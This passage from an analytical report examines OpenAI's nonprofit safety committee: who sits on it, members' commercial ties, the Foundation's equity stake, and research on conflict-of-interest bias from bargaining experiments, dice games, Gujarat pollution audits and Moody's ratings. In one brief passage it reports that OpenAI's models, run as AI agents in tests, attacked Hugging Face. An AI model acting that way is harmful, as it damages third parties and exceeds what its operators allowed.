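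The lawsuit also suggests that a decision by the committee would be hard to reconstruct. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering Bonta's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with his office and would continue to do so. If Bonta is right, even an enforcer with subpoena powers has struggled to learn what happened in a well-publicised incident.

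### After a stock market listing

OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Nothing in the memorandum ends the committee's powers when the company lists. The Foundation would also keep the control its Class N shares give it, including its say over whether new investors can vote on directors.

The Foundation could agree to weaken its own position, but it must give California's Attorney General 21 days' notice before consenting to any material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. These requirements give the state time to object or go to court, but the memorandum does not give it a veto.

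The approval right is harder to assess because it depends on the unpublished contract. Investors in private companies often have contractual rights that expire when the company goes public, and outsiders can't check whether this contract has a similar clause. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Foundation's control and the committee's contractual rights would continue if the company went public.

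A listing might provide the answer, because companies that list in the United States generally have to publish their material contracts and explain who controls the company. Bracy's coalition has urged the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, to require full disclosure of OpenAI's governance. Under the published terms, the powers would probably survive a listing, but the committee would have to use them under closer scrutiny because the share price could reflect a veto within minutes of its announcement.

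### The committee's members

When OpenAI signed the agreements, Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under them. But he thought much would depend on who its members were and what relationship they had to OpenAI (CalMatters, *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*).

OpenAI named Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman to the committee in September 2024. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment, it mentioned only Kolter and Christiano, so it is not certain that the other three remain. If they do, the committee has five members.

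Shortly before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain listed the directors' commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published in October 2026, added to that list some personal investments that became public in *Musk v. Altman*.

| Member | Role on the company's board | Background | Commercial ties in the two critical reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Nonvoting observer | Professor at Carnegie Mellon | None listed |
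| Paul Christiano | Nonvoting observer | AI safety researcher and government adviser | None listed |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Chief executive of Quora | Quora is a major OpenAI customer; he owns stock in Cerebras, an OpenAI supplier |
| Paul Nakasone | Director | Retired US Army general | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Director | Lawyer and former Sony executive | None listed |

Three of these five members also sit on the company's board. If the committee decides by majority vote, those three could approve a release over the objections of the two directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board. The agreements do not prevent this, because they restrict only the chair. California required the company's audit, pay and nominating committees to consist entirely of independent directors, but did not require this of the safety committee.

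Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second nonprofit-only director seven weeks before the deadline. He led research on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend, at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in the same field. The Foundation described him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". It did not say whether he still owns company stock from his time as an employee.

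According to a footnote to the announcement, Christiano will recuse himself from model evaluations and all matters related to OpenAI. The recusal applies to his work as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The footnote does not exclude him from the committee's decisions.

The Foundation's other six directors are Bret Taylor, Sam Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez and Robin Vince. All six sit on both boards, so of the eleven directors, only Kolter and Christiano serve on the nonprofit board alone.

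### Personal gain and the charity's gain

A larger endowment does not make the committee's members richer, because board members of a tax-exempt charity cannot take a share of its earnings (Fortune, 2026). If a veto reduced the value of the Foundation's stock by $2.6 billion, Kolter would not personally lose any money. In an ordinary company, directors and executives often own shares and lose money when the price falls.

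Some of the Foundation's directors have personal interests in OpenAI's success. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors at the time. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Vélez and Vince lead financial companies that are OpenAI customers, and Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

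Of these six, only D'Angelo is known to sit on the present committee. He owns stock in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the 2025 agreements, so his stock may gain from OpenAI's growth. The stock is only loosely connected to any one release, and neither report shows that it has affected his decisions. The other five have less direct influence over releases, though they sit on the board that oversees the committee.

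These ties and the endowment are separate problems. If the Foundation sold all its stock tomorrow, D'Angelo would still have his investment in Cerebras.

In its account of the board before the 2026 appointments, OpenAI calls every director except Altman independent, but the critics use a broader test. Paragraph 15 of the memorandum defines an independent director of the company as someone who isn't an employee or manager and has no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The company's board decides whether a director meets the second condition, so directors assess their own colleagues' independence.

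Serving on both boards may influence the committee's members more than the endowment does. In both roles, a member such as Seligman is supposed to consider only the mission when she decides on safety. But when she votes on the company's fundraising or budget, she may have to consider the interests of all its stockholders. A delay that costs the company $10 billion costs the Foundation only $2.6 billion, but a director who has just discussed a funding round will probably have the larger figure in mind.

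In 2025 Not For Private Gain doubted that "even the most informed and conscientious directors" could consistently keep the two roles apart. For directors who hold both, the agreements rely mainly on the annual training. It can clarify which duty applies in a given meeting, but directors will still know what the company stands to lose.

### Time, staff and information

The committee's members, all part-time, oversee a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence by September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to this oversight. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, mostly for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive.

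Testifying in *Musk v. Altman*, Taylor indicated that the Foundation did not have its own staff for AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A charity can oversee safety without doing research itself, but its committee needs someone to check the company's results.

Under paragraph 13 of the memorandum, the company must provide, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This right is strong on paper, but nine of the board's eleven members are also directors of the company. OpenAI has not published the agreement that puts the right into effect.

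Staff on loan from the company may also hesitate to challenge colleagues they will later return to. The Foundation could afford to hire its own specialists. A hundred of them at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, or about 0.06 percent of its holdings at the end of 2025. Defenders of the endowment could fairly argue that it gives the committee the means to be independent, though there is little sign so far that the Foundation has used it for this purpose.

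The chair's right to information is also limited. Kolter receives what the company's directors receive, so he may not learn about a problem that management has missed or has not reported to them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity by AI agents to a test on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company resumed similar tests on 7 July and later took a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs.

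### Assessments of the first year

Critics were cautiously positive when the agreements came out. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called them a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's original plan and said the committee's approval right was the most important change. It said it would watch whether the Foundation gave the committee proper resources, appointed an independent chief executive and disclosed more about how its directors handled their two roles.

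By September 2026 the coalition was more worried. It went through the agreements point by point and gave each commitment a status, including those that bear on the committee:

| Commitment | Status in September 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mission-only rule | Potentially noncompliant | Safety incidents cast doubt on the company's priorities |
| Approval right | Presumed compliant | The contract is not public |
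| Chair's access to company meetings | Presumed compliant | Kolter remained chair |
| Power to halt releases | Compliant | Kolter testified that the committee had requested delays |
| Staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No known staff for oversight |
| Second nonprofit-only director | To be determined | Christiano had not yet joined |
| Annual training | Presumed compliant | No public confirmation expected |

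Much of this is presumption, since the coalition had few documents to work from. Its doubts about the mission-only rule are based on the Hugging Face incident and other safety failures. These could be the result of commercial pressure or incompetence, and they do not show what the committee considered when it approved a release.

The *OpenAI Report Card* was harsher a month later, concluding that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It dismissed Christiano's appointment as the "bare minimum". That is fair as a description of the numbers, but it gives little weight to the choice of person, since OpenAI could have met the same requirement by appointing someone with no record of warning about AI.

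OpenAI has answered mainly by citing its governance structure and the people in it. When it appointed Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation argued that its governance was stronger with members "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". It also credited the Attorneys General with strengthening the framework. Neither point addresses the requests for the contract and the 2024 consent.

The Attorneys General defended the agreements at the outset. Jennings said that they required "primacy for safety and security", and Bonta said that his office had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Thirteen months later, in his complaint, Bonta accused OpenAI of "time and again prioritizing growth and rapid development over safety and accountability". OpenAI replied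 that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Bonta's allegations centre on how the company tested unreleased models, so proving them may show little about whether the Foundation's stock has influenced a release.

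## What experiments show about judging when one side pays

The mission-only rule can work only if directors can set the share price aside when they judge a model's risks. Since the early 1990s, psychologists and economists have tested whether people can set aside this kind of interest. They give participants a reason to prefer one answer, ask for an honest one, and measure how far the responses shift toward the preferred answer. Some of these experiments resemble the committee's position because the person judging gains nothing and someone else gets the money.

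### Two sides of one lawsuit

Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge in favour of one's own side while believing the judgement is fair. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people bargain under the threat of a strike that would cost both parties money. The negotiators' ideas of a fair settlement tended to favour their own interests.

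Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and others then ran an experiment based on a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Participants on opposing sides read the same case but formed different views of what was fair. The more biased the two sides were, the less often they settled. *Debiasing Biased Litigants* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reported that the bias was a cause of the deadlock, so people held on to these judgements even when doing so hurt them.

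Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed this work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and traced the bias to people evaluating information selectively. They also described a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where views of fairness were biased too. They found that researchers could reduce deadlock by helping bargainers correct their bias.

A committee member reading a safety report has plenty of room for selective evaluation. If one test suggests that a model could help an attacker and another suggests that it could not, the member can trust the reassuring one without lying. In a lawsuit, the other side would object to a selective reading of the evidence. Everyone on the committee serves the same charity, with the same endowment, so discussion among them may not expose a bias they share.

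### Paying people to be accurate

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether the bias disappears once people have a reason to get the answer right. The 112 participants, recruited through newspaper advertisements and flyers at two Pittsburgh universities, worked in groups of four: a buyer and a seller negotiating over a company called E-Settle, and an agent for each. All four read the same information about the company.

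The agents first advised their clients. Each then wrote a valuation that only the experimenters would see, and was told to make it as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose private valuation came within $3 million of theirs earned an extra $3.

The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents had nothing to gain by skewing these figures and lost money if the figures were too far off, so most of them seem to have believed what they wrote.

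The researchers also varied how the agents earned their basic pay. Some received a flat $9 however the negotiation went, some received more if their client got a better price, and others hoped the client would reward them with further business. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations. The agents on a flat fee are the closest match to the committee's members, who gain nothing personally from the endowment, and working for someone with an interest was enough to bias those agents. But the experiment had only 56 agents, spread over six combinations of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of personal gain.

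The agents knew their role had biased them, but they greatly underestimated how much. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their bias at 4.6 on average. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuation by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by about $0.1 million. Those estimates would explain a gap of about $1 million between the two groups, but the real gap was nearly $8 million. The agents could also bet on their own accuracy, and those with more accurate valuations were no more likely to do so.

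In another experiment with 112 people, Moore and colleagues paid every agent a flat fee and varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged paperwork, and some spent a few minutes chatting with them about their home towns and hobbies. The gap was a little smaller, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and closeness had no significant effect on it. Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased, by about $2 million, but this could have been chance.

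All these agents had just advised one side in a negotiation. The closest parallel on the committee is a member who also sits on the company's board and has just helped plan a funding round.

The same researchers also gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States five difficult cases for which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the others.

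Eight percentage points is a modest difference, and the cases were hypothetical. But it appeared even though no money depended on the answers, the auditors had an average of five years' experience, and they had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". Many were also wary because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. A real client who would pay fees next year would probably influence auditors more than a sentence of instructions.

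*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process moral seduction and argues that professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If this is right, a director could sincerely follow the mission-only rule and still be influenced by the endowment.

A bias of this size could matter more than the money lost by delaying a release. The buyers' agents valued the company 30 percent lower than the professors did. If the committee understated a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion disaster by the same proportion, it would overlook $30 billion of expected harm, more than eleven times the $2.6 billion loss from a delay in the earlier example. The comparison is only illustrative, since valuing a company is a different task from estimating the chance of a disaster.

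### When someone else collects the money

Researchers often study dishonesty with dice. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives money according to the report. Nobody can tell whether one person lied, but researchers can detect cheating across many people when they report more high numbers than chance would produce.

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, used a version of the die-rolling task for pairs, with 280 participants in Germany. The first player rolled and reported a number, then the second player saw that number, rolled and reported another. In the main condition, both earned money only if the reported numbers matched, and higher matching numbers paid more. Honest pairs would match 3.3 times in 20 rounds on average. The actual pairs reported an average of 16.3 matches, and half of the second players reported a match in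 every round.

The researchers then paid the second player a fixed €1 per round, so only the first player could gain from a match. The second players still reported 8.3 matches, about two and a half times the number expected from honest reporting. So some people will lie to benefit a stranger even when they gain nothing, although they do it much less than when they share the profit.

| Experiment | Who gains from a match | Average matches in 20 rounds |
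|---|---|---|
| Honest play | – | 3.3 |
| Weisel and Shalvi | Both players | 16.3 |
| Weisel and Shalvi | One person playing both roles | 11.0 |
| Weisel and Shalvi | Only the first player | 8.3 |
| Mokos and colleagues | Both players | about 4.1 |
| Mokos and colleagues | Both players and a charity | about 5.5 |

The last two rows come from *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (Mokos, Fedor and colleagues, 2026), which added a charity to the game. The researchers registered their main hypotheses and tests in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. All 144 participants, mostly science students in Budapest, took the second player's role. The first player was a computer program presented as a student elsewhere. For half of the participants, a win also brought a donation of 300 forints, less than one euro, to a charity of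 their choice: a dog shelter, a group helping children with leukaemia or a foundation against child poverty.

Participants reported about a third more matches when a charity gained, according to averages calculated from the researchers' regression. The difference was clear when the computer's reports were suspiciously high. It was similar in size when the computer seemed honest, but not statistically significant. Without a charity, participants did not report significantly more matches than chance would produce, whereas cheating was widespread in Germany. Mokos and colleagues suggest that helping a good cause relieves the guilt of cheating.

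Since the participants also gained, this experiment shows that a charity can serve as an excuse for a selfish act, but not what people would do for the charity alone. Lewis, Bardis and colleagues (2012) tested that more directly in *Drawing the line somewhere* by sending all the winnings to Cancer Research UK. They argued that the chance to donate encouraged more dishonesty than personal gain did. But their comparison group came from an earlier experiment, so the result may reflect differences between the participants rather than the effect of giving to charity.

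But in a later study, Buckle, Füllbrunn and Luhan found less cheating when the money went to another anonymous participant than when the person rolling the die kept it, according to Mokos and colleagues. Perhaps people are less willing to lie for an anonymous stranger than for cancer research. If so, the Foundation's directors face the stronger temptation, because its money is meant for curing diseases.

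Studies outside dice games suggest the same thing. The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni studied people hired to transcribe text, some of whose work led to charitable donations. According to Nautilus' *Why Doing Good Makes It Easier to Be Bad*, the workers cheated their employer more when they felt their own actions would bring money to charity. In another study, nearly 700 people online divided 100 cents between an orphan, whose photograph they saw, and either themselves or a charity. The Psychonomic Society's *Cruel to be kind but not cruel for cash* reports that they were more willing to deprive the orphan for a charity than for themselves.

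*White lies* (Erat and Gneezy, 2012) found that many participants refused to tell a lie even when it would benefit both themselves and the listener. A smaller but still noticeable group would tell a lie that cost them a little and helped the other person a lot. Because people differ in their willingness to lie, the choice of committee members may matter as much as their incentives.

Lying in dice-game experiments usually takes money only from the research budget, and the people who would suffer from a dangerous model are much easier to care about. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 versions of experiments in which groups could lie for profit, with 10,923 participants, and found less lying when it harmed third parties. Leib, writing in *Scientific American*, suggested that organisations could curb dishonesty by drawing more attention to its victims.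 The finding supports the defenders of the Foundation's stake, because a safety committee regularly considers potential victims. But the harm from a release is uncertain, so a director can decide that nobody will be hurt, whereas a player who lies about a die knows who loses by it.

There are reasons to be cautious about the combined figures. Nineteen of the 123 versions, with about 7 percent of the participants, came from papers co-written by Francesca Gino, and journals have retracted other papers by her over concerns about their data. A separate analysis, *The truth about lies* (2019), pooled 565 experiments on dishonesty. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected that even simple coin-flip studies differ too much to combine meaningfully. The direction of an effect within one well-run experiment is probably more reliable than an average across dozens of different games.

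None of these experiments tested what the committee faces, which is an ambiguous judgement where only a charity gains. The agents valuing E-Settle had to interpret uncertain evidence, but they worked for ordinary buyers and sellers. The dice players, who could sometimes help a charity, knew the right answer.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence from real decisions comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state in India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, who visited three times to measure air and water emissions. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

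Everyone involved agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates over false reports. But the usual price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), well below the cost of taking the measurements for most plants, so some auditors were presumably making up the measurements.

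The researchers identified 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules. These changed the auditors' position in several ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so that the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
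- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, and ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the better half.

Near the end of the experiment, the same colleges also rechecked a sample of plants still under the old rules. Auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of all readings at these plants as within the legal limits. For dust in chimney gases, the auditors reported 7 percent of plants above the limit, while the rechecks found 59 percent above it.

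The false readings clustered just below the limit. Under the old rules, 73 percent of the auditors' dust readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the rechecked readings. Reporting that a plant barely meets the limit attracts less attention than reporting that it is spotless. Risk estimates that clustered just below OpenAI's safety thresholds would be a similar warning sign.

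The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, since 39 percent of dust readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the rechecks. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid it than at plants that had hired it directly. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore does not fully explain the improvement.

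Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Much of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also enlarged the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

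Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, for example, a plant can secretly pay an assigned auditor for a good report.

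This makes the experiment weaker evidence on the endowment than it first appears. It shows that a judge's financial position can strongly affect what the judge reports, and that changing that position helps. But it leaves open whether ending a financial interest would be enough without rechecks, so it is not a basis for predicting what would happen if the Foundation sold its stock and changed nothing else.

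The auditors are also an imperfect match for the committee. Many must have known that their figures were false, and their income depended on pleasing the plant. OpenAI's own testers are more like the auditors in that the company that wants the release pays them. The committee is more like Gujarat's regulator, which received the reports and had to decide what to do. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its review was mostly a formality. Even a committee with no stake would have the same trouble if it could not rely on the tests.

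### Whether disclosure helps

Disclosing a conflict of interest is easier than removing it. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* notes that people often propose disclosure, but also that much of the problem is unintentional bias in well-meaning professionals. Cain's doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University examined how disclosure affects both sides and catalogued its "many shortcomings".

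The E-Settle experiments help explain why disclosing a conflict of interest might fail. The agents admitted to some bias but could not say how large it was or remove it. An audience told about a conflict would have even less idea how much to discount the advice. An adviser who has declared an interest may also feel freer to exaggerate.

Disclosing more about the Foundation's stake would achieve little, because its size is already public. A patient who learns that a doctor owns shares in a drug company can ask another doctor, but the public has no second committee to turn to. Disclosing the committee's decisions and the test results behind them would be more useful, because outsiders could then check its judgement.

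People are also poor judges of the rules that should apply to them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that physicians and financial planners were biased when they assessed conflict-of-interest policies for their own profession. The company's board decides whether its own directors are independent, and this finding is a reason to be wary of that arrangement.

### From participants to directors

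The money in these experiments was trivial, and it is unclear whether they understate or overstate the effect of a large endowment on a charity's directors. Weisel and Shalvi repeated their experiment with 236 people in Britain and found that doubling the payments made no difference to the number of matches. Across many more experiments, Leib and colleagues found that groups lied more when the incentives were larger. A potential loss of $2.6 billion is a far greater incentive than a few euros, but it would fall on a charity that already has more money than it can quickly spend, so a director may feel it less than a participant feels the loss of a $3 bonus.

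Most participants were young, and many were students. Leib and colleagues found less dishonesty in older groups, which is mildly reassuring about a committee of experienced professionals. Mokos's team suspected that their biology and psychology students cheated less than the German participants because the Germans had studied economics. Wouda and others replicated the German experiment with participants who also had a background in psychology, and found a similar but smaller effect.

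Expertise gives less protection when the evidence is ambiguous, as the professional auditors showed. They knew the accounting rules well, but the rules did not settle the cases. The committee is in a similar position when it reviews a model with capabilities that no earlier model had. When the tests are clear, an expert such as Kolter or Christiano should be much harder to mislead than a student valuing a company for the first time.

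A committee also discusses its decisions, whereas the agents wrote their valuations alone. Discussion can correct a mistake if someone is willing to object, but it can also spread bad behaviour. In the experiments Leib and colleagues combined, people lied more when their partners did, and lying increased over repeated rounds. Mokos's team describe another study in which participants who could chat anonymously before reporting a die roll soon cheated more. The committee has reviewed OpenAI's models since 2024, with several of the same members. If it accepts a weak safeguard once, it may find it harder to reject a similar one later.

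Unlike ordinary participants in a dice game, directors have legal duties and reputations that a public scandal could damage, so these experiments may overstate how dishonestly directors would behave. Legal penalties did not keep the Gujarat auditors honest, though, when they had little reason to think that anyone would check. At plants under the old rules, rechecks did not affect auditors' pay. Even so, there was tentative evidence that an auditor's reports became more accurate after the colleges unexpectedly repeated the auditor's readings at one of these plants.

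## What happened when other overseers had a stake

Credit rating agencies and universities have both had to judge things that they or their owners could profit from. These cases involved professionals making real decisions, and part of the financial interest was stock. However, the cases lack the controls of an experiment.

### Companies that Moody's owners had invested in

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The two largest, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), each use a scale of about 21 steps, called notches. A higher grade lets a company borrow more cheaply. The company that issues a bond usually pays for the rating, which gives every agency a reason to be generous.

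Moody's gained a second conflict of interest when it became a separately listed company in October 2000. Over the following decade, two investment firms, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5 percent of Moody's. They also owned shares in companies whose bonds Moody's rated. An analyst rating one of those bonds might gain nothing personally from a favourable rating, but it would help a part-owner of Moody's. OpenAI's committee members are in a somewhat similar position.

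Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou compared Moody's and S&P's first ratings of 9,550 bonds issued between 2001 and 2010 in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (2015). Both agencies had rated every bond, so a recession or a company's heavy debts should have affected both ratings. They then checked whether the gap between the ratings was different for 927 bonds from companies in which Berkshire or Davis had a substantial long-term holding. After allowing for the features of each bond and its issuer, they found that Moody's favoured these bonds by 0.467 notches relative to S&P. S&P was no tougher than usual on them, so the difference came from Moody's.

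The favour was larger where the owners had more at stake:

| Issuer of the bond | Extra favour from Moody's, in notches |
|---|---|
| Any company in the group | 0.467 |
| Companies held by Davis | 0.45 |
| Companies held by Berkshire | 0.588 |
| The tenth in which the two owned the largest stakes | 0.73 |
| The tenth that the two had held longest | 0.74 |

Moody's was also slower to downgrade these companies. When both agencies made the same downgrade, Moody's lagged S&P by about 71 days more for these companies than for others. A safety committee could show the same bias by taking longer to accept that a risk was serious, even if it never approved an obviously dangerous model.

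Fees don't explain this pattern well, because issuers paid for ratings before 2000 too. Kedia and colleagues also tested whether Berkshire and Davis had picked strong companies that Moody's would have favoured anyway. They looked at companies that the two investors already held before Moody's went public, and found that Moody's favoured them only after the investors became its owners.

The researchers found no sign that Moody's higher grades went with a lower risk of default, or that its rating changes moved the price of insurance against default more than usual. We would expect both if Moody's had better information about these companies. But none of the newly issued bonds in the group defaulted within two years, so defaults could not show whether the higher grades were wrong.

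The researchers estimated that the favourable ratings saved an issuer about $400,000 a year in interest on an average bond, and Berkshire and Davis owned only part of each issuer, so they gained little. It is hard to believe that anyone at Moody's knowingly risked the agency's reputation for such small sums. Deference to important owners seems more likely, though the study could not trace how the owners' interests came to influence the analysts. Buffett testified that he knew nothing about how Moody's assigned ratings.

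Rajgopal told Emory Business that the findings did not prove deliberate favouritism, "but there's a lot of statistical smoke". Moody's told the Financial Times that ownership of its shares had "absolutely no bearing" on its ratings. It could cite its April 2009 decision to take away the triple-A rating of Berkshire, its largest shareholder, which McIntyre reported in *Buffett & Berkshire* (2009). The downgrade shows that Moody's was willing to offend Berkshire in public, but it does not rule out bias. Another agency already had Berkshire on watch for a downgrade, and an average bias of half a notch would still leave room for many downgrades.

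Later work supports part of the finding. *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls* compared companies linked to Berkshire with an artificial control group and found persistent rating inflation after the listing. The evidence about S&P is weaker. The 2015 draft found that S&P favoured companies held by Goldman Sachs, briefly a large shareholder in S&P's parent, but *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) found only weak evidence that S&P favoured its parent's owners.

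Shared ownership is also so common that dividing bonds into two groups may be too crude. Jiang studied more than 1,500 of Moody's shareholders and calculated that, for 90 percent of the bonds Moody's rated between 2001 and 2016, at least one of those shareholders had invested in the issuer.

Only long-term owners seem to have received favourable treatment. Kedia and colleagues found no significant effect for large shareholders that had held at least 5 percent of Moody's for less than three years. A patient owner may still be able to tolerate a fall in the share price, but the finding suggests that people may defer more to an owner they expect to stay, and the Foundation is about as permanent as an owner can be.

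### Moody's before and after its listing

The same researchers studied whether the listing changed Moody's ratings in general. Moody's had been a division of Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company, since 1962. S&P was a useful comparison because it belonged to the publisher McGraw-Hill throughout the period.

Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2013), in *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?*, examined 8,505 new bonds from the five years before and the five years after Moody's stock market listing. On average, Moody's rated bonds 0.302 notches lower than S&P before the listing and 0.286 notches higher afterwards, a shift of 0.588 notches. The shift was 0.851 notches after allowing for differences between the bonds and their issuers. S&P's ratings hardly changed. The shift between 1999 and 2001 alone was 0.475 notches, so much of the change came quickly.

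Both agencies charged issuers for ratings before and after 2000, so fees alone cannot explain why Moody's loosened its ratings and S&P did not. But its stock market listing may have made Moody's more eager to win fees. It loosened ratings most for companies that issued large amounts of bonds, and for those that also issued many mortgage-backed securities and similar products, which were lucrative for the agencies to rate.

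Competition added to the effect. Fitch, the third-largest agency, expanded after 2000, and Moody's loosened its ratings more in industries where Fitch was strong. It also loosened them where Fitch had grown little, so competition was not the only cause.

Poor information is a less likely cause, because investors and agencies already know a great deal about companies that issue bonds. In their *Journal of Financial Economics* study, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014) reported little evidence that the higher ratings predicted defaults better. Moody's also considers how much investors recover after a default, but recovery rates had not risen significantly.

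The study covers one company and one event, and S&P was not especially strict itself. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports that both agencies later settled with the American government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The shift of 0.588 notches therefore measures how far Moody's moved relative to an imperfect benchmark.

### A price for every decision

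Moody's had a profit motive before 2000, since its parent, Dun & Bradstreet, was a listed company. But Dun & Bradstreet's share price reflected several businesses, so a strict rating policy at Moody's would barely have affected it. Once Moody's had its own share price, investors could see much more directly what its policies earned or cost.

The company also changed the basis for its managers' bonuses from revenue over two years to growth in earnings per share, revenue and operating profit. The chief executive's shareholding more than doubled between 2000 and 2002. Former employees told a government inquiry into the financial crisis that managers promoted compliant analysts and held back uncooperative ones. Moody's former compliance chief recalled an executive asking in front of board members, "How much revenue did Compliance bring in this quarter?" Raymond McDaniel, who became chief executive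 in 2005, testified that he had not seen "any particular difference in culture" after the listing.

Kedia and colleagues explain the change with a theory by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. If only one of a worker's two tasks is easy to measure, strong rewards for results will draw effort away from the other. Moody's could count its revenue every quarter, but it might need years to learn whether a rating was right.

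The committee's work has the same imbalance. If OpenAI's shares traded publicly and fell by 1 percent after a veto, anyone could calculate that the Foundation had lost about $2.75 billion at the November 2026 valuation, but nobody could calculate the losses from a disaster the veto had prevented. Before a listing, directors can estimate the cost of a delay, but they won't see a new share price until the next funding round, when many other things will have changed too.

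The change in share price on the day of a veto would not accurately measure its cost. Technology shares often move by more than 1 percent for unrelated reasons, and investors may overreact and then change their minds. But directors might remember the headline figure when they next faced a difficult decision about a model.

A stock market listing made Moody's less strict, but in principle a listing could make an overseer stricter. Investors who feared a disaster might sell their shares when an AI company released a model of doubtful safety, and directors would see the share price fall. Kedia and colleagues acknowledge that stock market pressure could have led Moody's to protect its standards, since its business depended on its reputation. One reason it didn't may be that many institutions had to hold highly rated bonds, so issuers needed ratings from an approved agency even if investors doubted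 the quality of those ratings.

The parallel with OpenAI is imperfect because Moody's was both the judge and the listed company. At OpenAI, the company would be listed, but the committee that judges its models would stay inside a charity that pays no stock bonuses. Pay and promotion, which influenced judgement at Moody's, would more directly affect the company's own staff, many of whom own its shares. A listing could therefore weaken the evidence staff give the committee, even if the members' own judgement didn't change.

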